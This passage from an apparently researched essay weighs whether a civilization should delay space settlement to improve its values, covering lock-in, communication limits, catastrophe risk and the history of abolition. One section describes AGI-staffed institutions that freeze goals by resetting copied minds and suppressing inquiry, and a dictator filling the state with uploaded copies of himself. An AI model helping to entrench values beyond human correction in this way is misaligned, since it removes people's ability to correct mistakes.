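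Some factors clearly multiply. On the total view, total wellbeing is the number of lives multiplied by their average wellbeing, so a billion galaxies of lives with zero average wellbeing are worth nothing. The evidence is weaker for other factors. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a person whose life goes well in every respect except for severe depression or chronic pain. They say her wellbeing might be much closer to that of a median person than to that of the most fortunate. This suggests that good things depend on each other, but not that they strictly multiply, because a median life is well above zero and a product with one factor near zero would also be near zero. A happy life with little knowledge still has the value of its happiness. If some factors multiply and others add, the loss lies between what a pure product and a pure sum would give, and nobody knows how many factors there are.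 The arithmetic illustrates how fast errors can compound, but it can't be used to estimate the value of any actual future.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of AI, stated a more extreme version of the idea earlier, in his blog essay *Value is Fragile* (2009). He claims that any future whose guiding goals do not inherit human morality in reliable detail "will contain almost nothing of worth". To show why, he imagines minds that each lack one human value but keep the rest. A mind without boredom might replay a single highly optimized experience until the end of time. A mind that wanted to feel it had made a discovery or a friend, but did not care whether it really had, would make neither. Another mind might make real discoveries but have no experiences, so nobody would enjoy them, though Yudkowsky is unsure whether such a mind is possible. He says that leaving out a single value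 would destroy all worth in some cases but not in every case.

Yudkowsky argues that the usefulness of boredom does not mean every successful mind would have it. Most minds, he says, would explore only as long as exploring served their goals, then keep repeating the best thing they had found. He considers wanting novelty for its own sake an accident of human evolution. His argument is aimed at minds that never had human values or have lost them. His standard example is a machine that wants only paperclips. Settlers who kept most of human morality would still get bored and care about their friends, so the argument gives less reason to expect a near-total loss from them. The argument is much more worrying when applied to descendants who redesign their own minds.

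### If value grows in proportion to resources

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view fussy if few likely futures come close to the best by its standards, and easygoing if many do. As a rough cut-off, a view is fussy if it rates fewer than 1 percent of futures as mostly great, assuming that people try no harder than they do today to bring about whatever is best. How fussy a view is depends largely on how value grows with resources.

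On proportional views, also called linear views, twice as many galaxies, used equally well, are worth twice as much. The total view is the standard example. An ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value, unless others used the remaining galaxies well. How the galaxies are used matters too, because some arrangement of matter and energy must yield more value per unit than any other, and the best future would repeat it everywhere. That arrangement might be a planet that flourishes for an epoch, or a moment of bliss in a computer the size of a sugar cube. If it yields more than twice as much value per unit as nearly every other arrangement, a civilization that chooses something else will probably lose more than half the achievable value.

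Moorhouse and MacAskill expect a gap that large because the value of things, relative to their cost, often has a fat tail, with a few items worth vastly more than the rest. They think this is true of global health programmes and of experiences. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023) asked people to compare their two most intense experiences, and over half rated the top one at least twice as intense as the other. Moorhouse and MacAskill call such surveys preliminary, and remembered intensity is weak evidence about the best possible use of a galaxy. They also argue that someone unsure whether there is a fat tail should still expect one, because even a small chance of an enormous gap raises the average a great deal.

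If value is proportional to the resources used, each year of delay loses one part in 5.5 billion of the achievable value, while mistaken values may lose 90 percent or more of the value in every galaxy the civilization settles. The yearly loss from delay would double to one part in 2.75 billion if value grew as the square of resources, and halve if it grew as the square root. In footnotes, Forethought dismisses views on which value grows faster than resources, partly because someone who held them would accept a high risk of extinction for the chance of settling space slightly sooner. That objection applies only if value grows far more steeply than the square.

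### If value has a ceiling

Many people doubt that value can grow forever and prefer a bounded view, on which no world can be better than some fixed maximum. The maximum might apply to the whole universe, including whatever aliens do in it. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that this changes little. The universe is probably far larger than the part we can observe, and may be infinite. If it contains many other civilizations, even 20 billion galaxies of human happiness would barely change the total. Over such a small change, value would rise almost in proportion to the number of galaxies, so error and delay would lose about as much value as on a proportional view.

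The result is different if the maximum applies only to the difference that humanity makes, and is low enough for humanity to approach. Suppose a civilization that uses n stars well has a value of n/(n + 1). One star gives a half, so common-sense utopia is already mostly great, and a hundred stars give 99 percent. If a civilization could settle all 10^22 stars, waiting a billion years would put a fifth of the galaxies out of its reach but lower its value by less than one part in 10^22. Mistaken values would also lose very little. If the settlers got only 1 percent of the possible value from each star, they would still have the equivalent of 10^20 stars used well. On this view a civilization has little reason to hurry or to perfect its values first. It does need to survive, but settling a few systems would be enough insurance.

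In the formula, good and bad things cancel before the ceiling applies. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it more natural to give good and bad things separate ceilings and then subtract. With g stars used well and b used badly, value becomes g/(g + 1) − b/(b + 1). A universe of 10^22 good stars and a single star's worth of misery is then worth only about half the maximum. One part in 10^22 of the world's present wealth, which Forethought puts at $400 trillion, is about four millionths of a cent.

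On this version of the view, a civilization that puts even one part in a million of what it settles to bad uses should stop expanding soon after it starts, and wait until it can eliminate nearly all suffering. As it expands, the good soon approaches its ceiling while the bad keeps growing, so value peaks at about 1,000 stars, where it is 0.998. At 10^22 stars both are at their ceilings, and the total is almost exactly 0, the same as if humanity had died out. Losing galaxies while it waited would not reduce the value it could achieve. If the bad has no ceiling, expanding to 10^22 stars would be far worse than extinction.

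### The case for an easy target

Of these views, only one makes a mostly great future easy to reach. It subtracts the bad from the good, then puts a low ceiling on the value humanity itself adds. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this view implausible. If galaxies of misery exactly balanced galaxies of happiness, for a total value of 0, adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would make the future mostly great, which seems absurd. A view that values only the difference we make can also favour one option when another is at least as likely to reach any given level of total value in the universe. And since the value of the best futures has a ceiling while the badness of the worst may have none, a small chance of a terrible future can make extinction look attractive.

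OscarD, a commenter on the EA Forum summary, suggested avoiding the absurd jump by multiplying average wellbeing by a function of population that levels off as the population grows. One more happy solar system among billions would then hardly change the total. MacAskill replied that Yew-Kwang Ng had already proposed a view of this kind, and that under it the value of one region would still depend on what happens elsewhere and near-term extinction would probably still look very good. OscarD agreed that these were serious weaknesses and said he leans towards the total view.

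Still, the easy-target position has a lot of common-sense support. Nearly everyone in common-sense utopia has a wonderful life, and none of them is worse off for lacking a second galaxy. If the values of different goods add rather than multiply, a future with little variety or grandeur keeps the value of its happiness. And if people need only enough of each good thing, general abundance might supply it without anyone working out the correct theory of ethics. Moorhouse said in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* (2026) that some such views are "not totally doomed". His example was someone who only wants their own part of the universe to be as they wish and the rest to contain nothing repugnant.

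He and MacAskill suspect, however, that a psychological habit makes the target look easier to reach than it is. People often believe that one more improvement would make their lives nearly perfect, and when they get it they find something else to want. In the same way, people in a future that looks ideal to us might see as much room for improvement as we do. Moorhouse also warned in the thread that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best may sound barren, yet it could be vastly better than the present world, and its joys would be real. A future with a huge value error would fall far short of the ideal, but people could still live very happily in it.

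### The sixty–forty gamble

Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their conclusion has an uncomfortable consequence, which is that we should prefer a 60 percent chance of eutopia and a 40 percent chance of extinction to many futures that seem truly wonderful, even if those futures were guaranteed. On their scale, eutopia is worth at least 0.9, so the gamble is worth at least 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, which is more than any future that is not even mostly great. On a proportional view the consequence is far more extreme. If common-sense utopia is worth 10^−22 of the best future, even a one-in-a-billion chance of eutopia is worth trillions of times as much. In the summary, they report that their intuitions strongly favour a guaranteed common-sense utopia over a 10 percent chance of the best future, but they conclude that these intuitions are mistaken.

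Forethought's footnotes defend the consequence by distinguishing hoping for the gamble from choosing it. One can think the gamble more valuable and also think it very wrong to impose such a risk on other people. This answers anyone who accuses Moorhouse and MacAskill of recommending the gamble, but the gamble also seems a bad thing to hope for. It might seem bad because we recoil from the deaths of everyone now alive. OscarD complained that extinction in the essay could be violent or peaceful, and MacAskill agreed that the definition needed to be more specific. In the summary, however, extinction comes only after a few hundred years, so nobody alive today would die in it, yet the guaranteed utopia still seems better.

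Part of the difficulty is that gambles define the scale's numbers, so it cannot represent someone who believes that the best future is vastly better than common-sense utopia but is unwilling to risk so much for it. Anyone who refuses the gamble counts as rating the utopia above 0.54, which makes caution about risk look like an easygoing view of value. The common intuition may be a sound judgement about risk but weak evidence of how much better the best futures would be. A cautious person could agree with Moorhouse and MacAskill that common-sense utopia leaves most possible goods uncreated, and still prefer it to the gamble.

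The sixty–forty gamble matters to a civilization deciding when to expand only if waiting is dangerous. Suppose the civilization could launch now and be sure of a pleasant future that falls far short of the best, or wait 10,000 years. Each year it waits, there is some chance, called the hazard rate, that it destroys itself or permanently loses the ability to expand. If the hazard rate is one in 20,000 a year, its chance of avoiding both is about 61 percent. Even if avoiding both guaranteed a near-best future, the choice would be almost exactly the sixty–forty gamble, and anyone who rejects the gamble should reject the wait. If the hazard rate is one in 10 million a year, the total risk is only 0.1 percent, and the intuition against the gamble is hardly an objection to waiting.

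### Whether fragile value leaves much to gain

Carl Shulman, another writer on the long-term future, raised a different objection in the discussion under the summary. If value is the product of a great many factors, a civilization that corrects some of its mistakes will still be making many others. Its future might improve tenfold, from 10^−10 to 10^−9 of the value of the best possible future, and still be a near-total failure. He argued that far more is at stake if value is not so fragile and better knowledge, wealth and bargaining tend to correct mistakes. It would then be most useful to prevent a disaster that spoils an otherwise good outcome, such as a permanent dictatorship with bizarre aims.

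MacAskill replied that the objection holds with a hundred factors but may not with five. If five factors are each at 80 percent, perfecting one raises the total from 33 to 41 percent. With a hundred factors at 80 percent, perfecting one also raises the total by a quarter, but only from about 2.0 × 10^−10 to 2.5 × 10^−10. He added that people could concentrate on cases where a society has all but one factor right, or improve all the factors together.

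Delay removes a fraction of whatever the civilization would have achieved. If we knew how fragile value was, only the proportional improvement from waiting would matter, and a gain of a quarter would justify the same delay in either example. Since we do not know, someone who thinks both examples are possible, and measures their value by the same ethical theory, should give far more weight to the one with five factors, because much more value depends on the decision there. If Shulman is right, the launch date should therefore be chosen mainly to suit the possibility that a good outcome is within reach.

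MacAskill's estimate lies between the extremes. According to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, he once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 percent of what it might be. Arguments about whether people would come to share good values and act on them moved him closer to 10 percent, and he later settled on 5 to 10 percent. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, but aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them, and people could likewise reach a very good future by aiming for it. His estimate implies an expected shortfall of 90 to 95 percent. This is a personal judgement that covers every way a surviving civilization could fall short, so the part due to mistaken values may be smaller.

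Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the search for eutopia to a voyage to a small uninhabited island. A participant in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* agreed that the island is small, but would rather improve the ship, so that society keeps improving even if it never reaches the island. This is consistent with Moorhouse and MacAskill's scale, on which raising a future from 10 to 20 percent of the best is worth as much as raising it from 80 to 90. A civilization that delays expansion can therefore gain from any lasting improvement in its values, and need not wait until it has found the ideal.

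## Whether mistakes could be corrected after expansion

Waiting to expand makes sense only if there is a real chance that a mistake made at home would stay with the settlers for a large part of the time their galaxies can support life. Suppose a civilization launches with mistaken values that lose 40 percent of what it could achieve, its settlers correct them after a million years, and each galaxy can support life for a trillion years. The mistake then loses 40 percent of a millionth of the total, or one part in 2.5 million. Staying at home for the same million years to correct it first would lose one part in 5,500 to the expansion of space. On these figures, settlers do far better to leave now and correct their values after they arrive, provided they don't use up their resources in the first million years or do something else that can't be undone.

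### Degrees of lock-in

Lock-in is a state in which nobody can change a civilization's values or institutions, or almost certainly nobody will. The definition includes the second case because of an objection MacAskill makes in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He argues that a definition based on impossibility alone would leave out a ruler who could reform society but never does, a central example of what people fear.

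Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, defines a feature of the future as locked in at some moment if its long-run form was notably uncertain before that moment and is much less uncertain afterwards. Human extinction is a lock-in by this test, and so is the departure of many independent groups in different directions if nobody can ever coordinate them again. The definition also covers the settled opinion of a wise society that has thought for ages and is unlikely to change its mind, which the paper counts as a drawback. Only the lock-in of mistakes matters for the launch decision.

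Correcting a mistake after expansion may be physically impossible, because no message can reach the people making it. It may be possible but resisted, because the settlers would fight it or because their makers designed them never to want it. Or it may only be slow, because news takes millions of years to arrive and institutions take as long to respond. Slow correction loses little, as the opening example shows, so the case for waiting depends on the risk that correction would be impossible or resisted.

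### Messages across the reachable universe

Anyone leaving today could travel at most about 8.25 billion light years, half the radius of the reachable universe, and still return. Ord explains that no traveller or signal can return from beyond that distance. The sphere within that distance holds only an eighth of the reachable volume.

In *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022), the physicist Jay Olson calculates how much of a spreading civilization could exchange a given number of signals with home. A probe that travels a distance R at a fraction v of light speed uses up R/v of the reachable radius, since light could have gone that far in the meantime. Each signal between the new settlement and home uses up another R. If the two are to exchange n signals, R/v + nR cannot exceed the reachable radius, so the share of the settled volume close enough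 to do this is 1/(1 + vn)³.

| Speed of expansion | Share of settled volume that can report home | Share that can also receive a reply |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent of light speed | 58 percent | 36 percent |
| 50 percent | 30 percent | 13 percent |
| 80 percent | 17 percent | 6 percent |
| Close to light speed | 12.5 percent | 4 percent |

If a civilization expands faster than about 26 percent of light speed, most of it can never get a signal back to its home galaxy. Settlements within the Local Group can communicate indefinitely, and one in the nearest large galaxy outside it, 6 million light years away, has time for about 2,770 signals. Olson estimates around 70 for the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, 230 million light years away.

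These limits stop the home civilization from learning what distant settlers have done, but they are much less of an obstacle to sending advice outwards, because light is faster than a probe. If probes fly straight to their target galaxies at 80 percent of light speed, a message sent t years after the launch overtakes them 4t light years from home. A message sent after 10,000 years of debate would therefore overtake the probes after 40,000 light years, long before they reached another large galaxy. Even a message sent three billion years late would eventually reach every settlement. MacAskill imagines small spacecraft building an array of radio telescopes on arrival to receive further instructions.

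With such receivers, a civilization could launch early and settle its moral questions afterwards. But settlers who obey messages will obey whoever controls the transmitter, which might be a tyrant who seized power at home after they left, or a rival who had learned to imitate the signal. Home could not check whether settlers beyond half the radius had listened. The physical limits don't determine whether settlers can correct themselves, since the inhabitants of a galaxy that nobody will ever hear from again can abolish slavery as easily as its founders could have.

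### Why settlers might keep a mistake

Conquest ended some of history's worst regimes, including Nazi Germany after 12 years. That kind of correction may be impossible in space. MacAskill argues that if star systems are much easier to defend than to seize, whoever holds them first could hold them indefinitely, and any later trades or gifts would start from that first allocation. A first-come, first-served rule would favour whoever was strongest when the launches began, an auction would favour whoever was richest, and a principled scheme would preserve any mistakes its designers had made.

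Societies also change from within, partly because the old die and the young think differently. MacAskill cites Max Planck's view that science advances this way, and suggests that moral progress may too. People who could choose their successors' values might therefore prevent new dissenters from appearing, and a regime that designed its citizens to agree with it would not need to monitor them. MacAskill's extreme example is a Stalin who uploads his mind to a computer and fills the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A milder one is a believer who edits his own brain so that no evidence can shake his faith.

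It is unclear whether longer lives alone would do much to entrench a regime. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Sandberg in which ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years. They contrast this with the economist Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. If Sandberg is right, rulers mostly lose power for reasons other than ageing, and immortality would matter mainly in combination with loyal enforcers.

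*AGI and Lock-in* discusses enforcers of this kind. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. An institution staffed by AGI could store its goals as complete minds that can judge new cases, whereas readers of a written constitution have to guess what its drafters meant. Keeping several copies would help protect these minds from corruption. If each copy of a record has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of damage, the chance that a majority of copies is wrong is about 3 in a million with three copies and one in 100 million with five. Storing the copies far apart protects them from accidents that would destroy several at once.

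Perfect copying does not guarantee stable values, however, because a mind that learns may change its views even if its hardware works perfectly. Finnveden and colleagues propose restarting an unaltered copy of the original mind whenever a hard case arises, giving several copies the evidence in different orders, and having them compare their verdicts. Minds that had learned little would supervise those that had learned a lot. If some argument kept causing trouble, the institution could avoid it or stop philosophical inquiry altogether. These precautions against corruption would be equally effective at preventing the correction of a mistaken constitution.

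Finnveden and colleagues claim in *AGI and Lock-in* that lock-in is feasible, but leave open whether anyone would pursue it. They think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, setting aside encounters with aliens. This depends on people learning to give AI systems the goals they intend, which Finnveden and colleagues expect to be possible with enough time and effort. Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, called lock-in one of the weakest parts of his argument that this century could shape the very long run, partly because he had no detailed technical report to support it. *AGI and Lock-in* supplies much of that detail, but no society has tried the methods it describes.

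A regime need not have all these tools at the start. MacAskill describes rulers who secure ten years in power, use them to secure another twenty, then another forty, and calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Twenty such steps would cover about ten million years, but if each carried a 5 percent risk of failure, the chance of completing all twenty would be only 36 percent. To last indefinitely, the rulers would also need the risk to keep shrinking. If it halved at each step from 5 percent, they would have about a 90 percent chance of never falling.

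### Catastrophes that any settlement could start

Some mistakes may be impossible to correct because they leave nobody alive to correct them. Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, argues that a galaxy full of independent settlements would almost inevitably destroy itself. One of his examples is vacuum decay. Space may not be permanently stable, and if it isn't, a sufficiently violent event might start a bubble of altered physics that spreads at the speed of light and tears apart all matter. Another example is a self-copying machine built to hunt down civilizations. A single settlement could start either one, by accident or on purpose, and even if the yearly chance were tiny, enough settlements and enough time would make it close to certain.

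In the discussion that followed, Ord offered a simple model. Each planet has a 10 percent chance per century of destroying its own civilization and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying everyone's. Survivors can resettle a dead planet, so civilization as a whole ends only if every planet fails in the same century or one starts a galactic catastrophe. With one planet, the risk is about 10 percent per century. The risk is lowest with six planets, at about 7 in a million. After that, each new planet adds more danger than protection, and with a million planets the risk is 63 percent per century.

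Stone's conclusion depends on the model's assumption that the rate of galactic catastrophe is constant. If settlements became safer quickly enough, the total risk could stay well below certainty. One commenter, Buck, expected people to send AI monitors with the settlers to prevent anything so dangerous. Others objected that vacuum decay could be possible in principle without anyone being able to trigger it, and that a civilization could probably defend itself against hostile machines, for example by moving its assets unpredictably so that distant weapons missed. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on the same post argued that backups under a shared government could restore whatever a local disaster destroyed. Stone agreed about local damage but doubted that any defence existed against vacuum decay.

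Stone (2026) is less alarmed in his sequel, *What to do in a vulnerable universe*. He puts the probability that such risks are real and could end a galactic civilization at between 20 and 70 percent, "depending on the day". He also accepts that the problem would largely disappear if advanced societies tended to reach the same moral conclusions, since they would only need to agree not to risk destroying everything. If societies don't converge, a civilization could limit the resources each settlement controls, reduce the differences between settlements, or keep their number small. It could keep the number small by harvesting distant stars with machines and letting people live only near home.

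The catastrophe argument is mostly a reason to agree on rules before leaving, and such rules might take far less time to work out than ethics as a whole. Even then, the first ship might not have to wait for them, because Stone expects later, faster ships to overtake it and bring its passengers into the agreement. But he also wants a government that nobody could overthrow or evade. That would be a lock-in, so a civilization would have to be as sure of its constitution as of its values before expanding under it. Stone concedes that an enforcer powerful enough to police a galaxy could become corrupt or cause the catastrophe it was meant to prevent.

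### Why errors might fade

Nothing people have built has yet lasted even a hundred thousand years, so we might expect the mistakes settlers take with them to disappear too. In a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, events that cancel the difference an action has made arrive at a constant average rate, so the chance that the difference survives falls exponentially with time. His example is an effort to prevent extinction, but the reasoning also fits an error at launch. If a cancelling event has a one-in-a-million chance of happening each year, the error has a 37 percent chance of surviving for a million years and about one chance in 22,000 of surviving for ten million. On average it lasts a million years, a tiny part of a trillion-year future.

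The same events would erase the benefits of waiting. If a civilization spent 10,000 years improving its values before expanding, and its settlers' values then drifted for millions of years, the improvement would be lost too. Ord thinks it unclear whether a far-flung civilization's values would drift for the better or the worse. Descendants of the slave-holding Athenians might abandon slavery and take up something worse. Expansion would continue either way, since, as Olson points out, the settlers of each galaxy need only some reason of their own to settle the next. The case for launching early is much stronger if settlers' values tend to improve than if they merely change.

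MacAskill rejects the assumption of a constant rate. He thinks societies could change unpredictably and then settle, like a roulette ball. New technologies have overturned many societies, but a civilization will eventually have invented nearly everything it can. Conquest would stop if defence became easy enough, and leaders would stop being replaced if they no longer died. Finnveden and colleagues add that a society with some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state will almost certainly enter one eventually. The two pictures are compatible, because an error might be easy to remove for a few thousand years and nearly permanent after that. The outcome would then depend on whether the settlers correct the error before their society becomes stable.

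### The persistence probability

Let p be the probability that an error present at launch lasts for most of the settlements' history. If settlers have a one-in-10,000 chance each year of correcting the error and a one-in-90,000 chance of entrenching it, the probability that entrenchment comes first is 10 percent, and so is p. Nobody can measure either rate for a civilization that doesn't exist yet, so any value of p is a judgement.

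The expected loss from the error is roughly its size multiplied by p, the probability that it persists, because an error that the settlers correct early causes almost no loss. The Athenian expansion had a value error of 40 percent, so the expected loss is 40 percent if p is 1, 4 percent if p is 10 percent, and 0.04 percent if p is one in a thousand. Even 0.04 percent is about 220 times the loss from a delay of 10,000 years. If settlements decide for themselves, p can be read as the share of them that keep the error. If they all run on the same copied goals, either all of them keep it or none do. On the total view, the expected loss is the same in both cases.

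The founders partly control p. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could be stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as voting or moral reflection. Settlers with such an institution, and with receivers for news from home, would have a lower p than settlers sent out under a fixed creed. The founders could arrange this without giving up any galaxies, but they would first have to suspect that they might be wrong. MacAskill observes that people who are sure of their values may think it reckless not to lock them in, because some future enemy could then replace those values. The founders with the most mistaken values could easily be the ones who take the most care to make them permanent.

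## What moral progress is and what history shows about it

Suppose the slave-holding Athenians could have launched space probes but waited some 2,300 years, until today, when slavery is illegal in every country. They would have avoided a value error of 40 percent and lost about one part in 2.4 million of the reachable universe. The delay would have been well worth it, but this example supports waiting in general only if people's values tend to improve with time. Slavery may have ended because people correct their moral mistakes when they have long enough to notice them. Or the Athenians' heirs may have been lucky, and another 2,300 years could leave them with worse values.

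### Improvement and mere change

A civilization makes moral progress when its values move closer to the correct ones, or to those it would endorse after full reflection. The two halves of this definition suit different theories of morality. Moral realists hold that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks. On their view, slavery was wrong in Athens even if every Athenian approved of it. For realists, progress means that people's beliefs come closer to the moral facts, and a civilization could reflect for a million years, reach unanimity and still be mistaken.

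Anti-realists deny that there are objective moral facts, or that anyone can know them. Many of them still believe in progress, which they measure by what people would accept if they were well informed and reasoned consistently. Aristotle's defence of slavery, for example, depended on his belief that some people are slaves by nature, and he would have had to abandon the defence if he had learned that no one is. But two civilizations with different starting convictions might both reflect perfectly and still disagree, even though each had improved by its own standard. Waiting would then bring a civilization closer to its own ideal, which might differ from ours.

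A more sceptical possibility is that values merely change, and each generation approves of the result because it grew up with it. If a society's values were a point on a line that moved one step left or right each generation at the toss of a coin, the point would typically be about 5 steps from where it started after 25 generations, and about 10 after 100. People who judged the past by their own position would find their distant ancestors badly wrong and their recent ones less so. Wherever the coin had taken them, they would conclude that values had been improving for centuries, while the Athenians, judging the same changes by their own position, would see a long decline.

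Our approval of our own values is therefore no evidence of progress, since we would approve of them whether or not they had improved. Agreement between separate societies is better evidence. Two societies that start with the same values and each drift one random step per generation typically end up about 14 steps apart after 100 generations. If societies instead come to hold the same values, something other than drift must be drawing them together, and a moral realist can propose that it is the truth.

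### The argument from convergence

The philosopher Michael Huemer argues in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016) that societies almost everywhere have converged towards more liberal values. By this he means that people increasingly regard each other as moral equals, respect individual dignity and oppose needless violence. In the prehistoric and tribal societies he cites, other people caused an estimated 10 to 30 percent of deaths. Europe's murder rate has fallen from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. No country in 1800 was a democracy by modern standards, and about half are now.

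Huemer argues that this trend cannot be chance. He lists nine issues on which attitudes have moved in the liberal direction: war, murder, slavery, democracy, votes for women, segregation, torture, execution and colonization. If each had been equally likely to move either way, the probability of all nine moving in the liberal direction would be 1 in 512. Genetic change is too slow to be the cause, since the United States abandoned its segregation laws within a few years in the 1960s. Economic change might explain the end of slavery, but Huemer thinks votes for women and the decline of torture would then each need a separate explanation, and it would be a coincidence that all these causes pushed attitudes in the same direction.

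Huemer concludes that liberal values have spread because they are correct, and that people can recognize moral truths, very imperfectly, by the same kind of reasoning that gives them mathematics. In any society a few people are slightly less biased than the rest. They tend to argue better than their opponents and to hold influential positions, so they move opinion a short distance. The next generation of reformers starts from there, so nobody has to see the whole truth. John Locke argued for tolerating other religions but not atheists, and once people had accepted his position, it was easier for others to go further. If Huemer is right, a civilization that waits can expect its values to keep improving, provided that reformers are free to speak and others are free to listen.

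Jeroen Hopster's *Explaining historical moral convergence* (2019) accepts that there is a trend, though a less robust one than Huemer suggests, and explains it without appealing to moral facts. Hopster points out that the changes influenced each other. Campaigners for sexual and racial equality borrowed each other's appeals to rights, and the end of empires helped to spread democracy. If all nine changes had a single cause, the chance that they would all follow the trend is one half, not one in 512. Societies also copied and pressured each other, and bargained. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, for example, came out of negotiations at the United Nations after a war that had discredited extreme racism. Many countries were also becoming richer, healthier and better educated, and were facing similar problems of cooperation with strangers.

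Hopster also gives reasoning a role. Someone who condemns dog fighting but eats meat from factory farms has to find a relevant difference between the two or change one of the judgements. He notes that the demand for consistency can just as easily make people less inclusive, because they can meet it by withdrawing concern as well as by extending it. Which they do depends on their other beliefs and their experiences.

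A civilization deciding whether to wait needs to know whether the causes of past changes in values would keep operating during the wait, without having to settle whether Huemer or Hopster is right about the nature of morality. The reformers Huemer describes would be at work in any open society, but several of Hopster's causes, such as the shock of the world wars, were particular to their time.

### Safety and the reach of moral concern

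In *Toward a Naturalistic Theory of Moral Progress* (2016), Buchanan and Powell study one kind of progress, the growth of moralities that include outsiders. They argue that humans evolved to develop a morality that favours insiders if they detect signs of threat from other groups while growing up, and to be more open to an inclusive morality if they grow up in safety. In their book *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, they call inclusive morality a "luxury good" because it becomes common and stable only where people have escaped the harsh conditions in which humans evolved. If those conditions return, the gains can disappear.

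Huemer considers and rejects a similar hypothesis, that a gene makes people liberal when they are well off and secure. He sees no reason why natural selection would have favoured such a gene, and he observes that the rich and secure aristocrats of the past oppressed everyone else. Buchanan and Powell's version partly escapes the second objection, because an aristocrat can be rich and still grow up expecting war with his neighbours. But Christopher Leslie Brown, a historian of the slave trade, pointed out in an interview with 80,000 Hours that Rome was exceptionally wealthy and held slaves on an enormous scale, and that the richest European nations of the eighteenth century were deeply committed to slavery. Safety and wealth may make it possible for concern for outsiders to spread, but they don't guarantee it.

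Buchanan and Powell's account supports MacAskill and Ord's proposal that a civilization make itself safe before it begins to reflect. It also implies that the moral improvement would last only as long as the safety. Settlers who learned that a rival was approaching might return to an exclusive morality, however carefully their ancestors had reflected. If the response depends on signs of threat, a false alarm could also trigger it.

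### Whether slavery would have ended anyway

Huemer's theory implies that the abolition of slavery was probable, because slavery is seriously unjust, people's moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, and people tend to abolish what they generally regard as seriously unjust. MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that abolition was far from inevitable. The historian Wyman-McCarthy (2023) explains in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* that MacAskill credits the end of slavery to thinkers, politicians, formerly enslaved activists and rebels who acted at "a moment of plasticity", when events could have gone several ways. MacAskill relies heavily on Brown's *Moral Capital* (2006), which traces the origins of the British campaign against slavery.

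Brown told 80,000 Hours that, given the state of the world in the eighteenth century, the changes of the nineteenth were "very unlikely". A long tradition in Roman and medieval law held that slavery was contrary to nature, and Britons who learned about the Atlantic slave trade were often horrified but did nothing. An organized attempt to stop it began only in the 1780s. During the American Revolution, British and American politicians had blamed each other for slavery, which made a political issue of something nearly everyone had taken for granted. After the war, Quakers and a young campaigner named Thomas Clarkson turned the issue into a national movement. The slave trade was at its height when they attacked it, and Brown knows of no slaveholders in the Americas who gave up slavery because it had become unprofitable.

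The best-known case for the opposite view is the historian Eric Williams's *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), which attributed abolition partly to the falling profits of the British West Indies. Wyman-McCarthy reports that research in the 1970s disproved this part by showing that slavery remained lucrative well into the nineteenth century. Industrialization may still have contributed to abolition in another way. In *Structural Transformation and Value Change*, Figueroa and Fouka (2023) argue that it gave power to people who had little to lose from abolition and already tended to support it. They collected about 12,000 antislavery petitions that British towns sent to Parliament between 1788 and 1833, and found that places with more industry petitioned more. To separate the effect of industry from other local differences, they estimated it using the locations of coal deposits and medieval water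 mills.

Figueroa and Fouka also studied members of Parliament in 1833, when Britain abolished slavery in its colonies. Members with industrial interests were more likely to vote against the slaveholders. Only one manufacturer in Parliament had links to plantations, compared with 30 percent of members with merchant interests and 7 percent of those with titles. Economic interest cannot be the whole explanation, because titled members were no more supportive of abolition than merchants, though fewer of them had plantation links. The industrialists also spoke more about harm and fairness in debates on every subject. Hopster cites Nigel Pleasants's argument that abolition could succeed only once wage labour had become a workable alternative to slavery.

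On this evidence, industrialization made abolition easier to win, but it remains doubtful whether a similar campaign would have started anyway. Figueroa and Fouka themselves trace the campaign's origins to Quaker activists. Brown adds that industry would not have removed every motive for slavery, because people have also kept slaves as servants, soldiers and officials, and for sexual exploitation. But he grants that abolition became far more likely once a movement existed, and that the movement persisted for nearly fifty years until political conditions favoured it. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown is more cautious about the odds. He denies that abolition was a natural part of modernization, but says he is not claiming it was unlikely, and that nobody can know how events would otherwise have gone.

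80,000 Hours also argues that if abolition had been inevitable, we would expect several independent movements in different societies, but a lasting one arose only once. This is strong evidence against the idea that any society will turn against slavery if it has a few centuries to think. It is weaker evidence against the claim that industrial societies will, because Britain industrialized first and then used its power to suppress the slave trade elsewhere. We therefore can't observe whether an industrial France or Japan would have produced its own movement.

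An event can be unlikely in any one century and still be close to certain in the long run. Suppose each century has a 2 percent chance of a successful movement against slavery. Fifty centuries would pass without one about 36 percent of the time, so the long wait before the 1780s would not be surprising. Over the ten thousand years of MacAskill's proposed debate, the chance of at least one would be 87 percent. But if the chance is only 0.1 percent a century, that figure falls to under 10 percent. One success is too little evidence to choose between these rates, and both figures overstate the chance of lasting abolition if people might make slavery permanent before a movement succeeds or bring it back afterward.

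### From two centuries to ten thousand years

Most of Huemer's evidence comes from the last two centuries, a period equal to 2 percent of a ten-thousand-year wait. Huemer lists the dates on which 49 countries abolished slavery, but Brown believes that no country did so without the example or force of the British Empire. If he is right, the 49 abolitions are little more than one independent case. Murder rates began to fall before Britain was powerful, so their decline is more independent evidence, but it may owe more to wealth, health and education than to better moral judgement.

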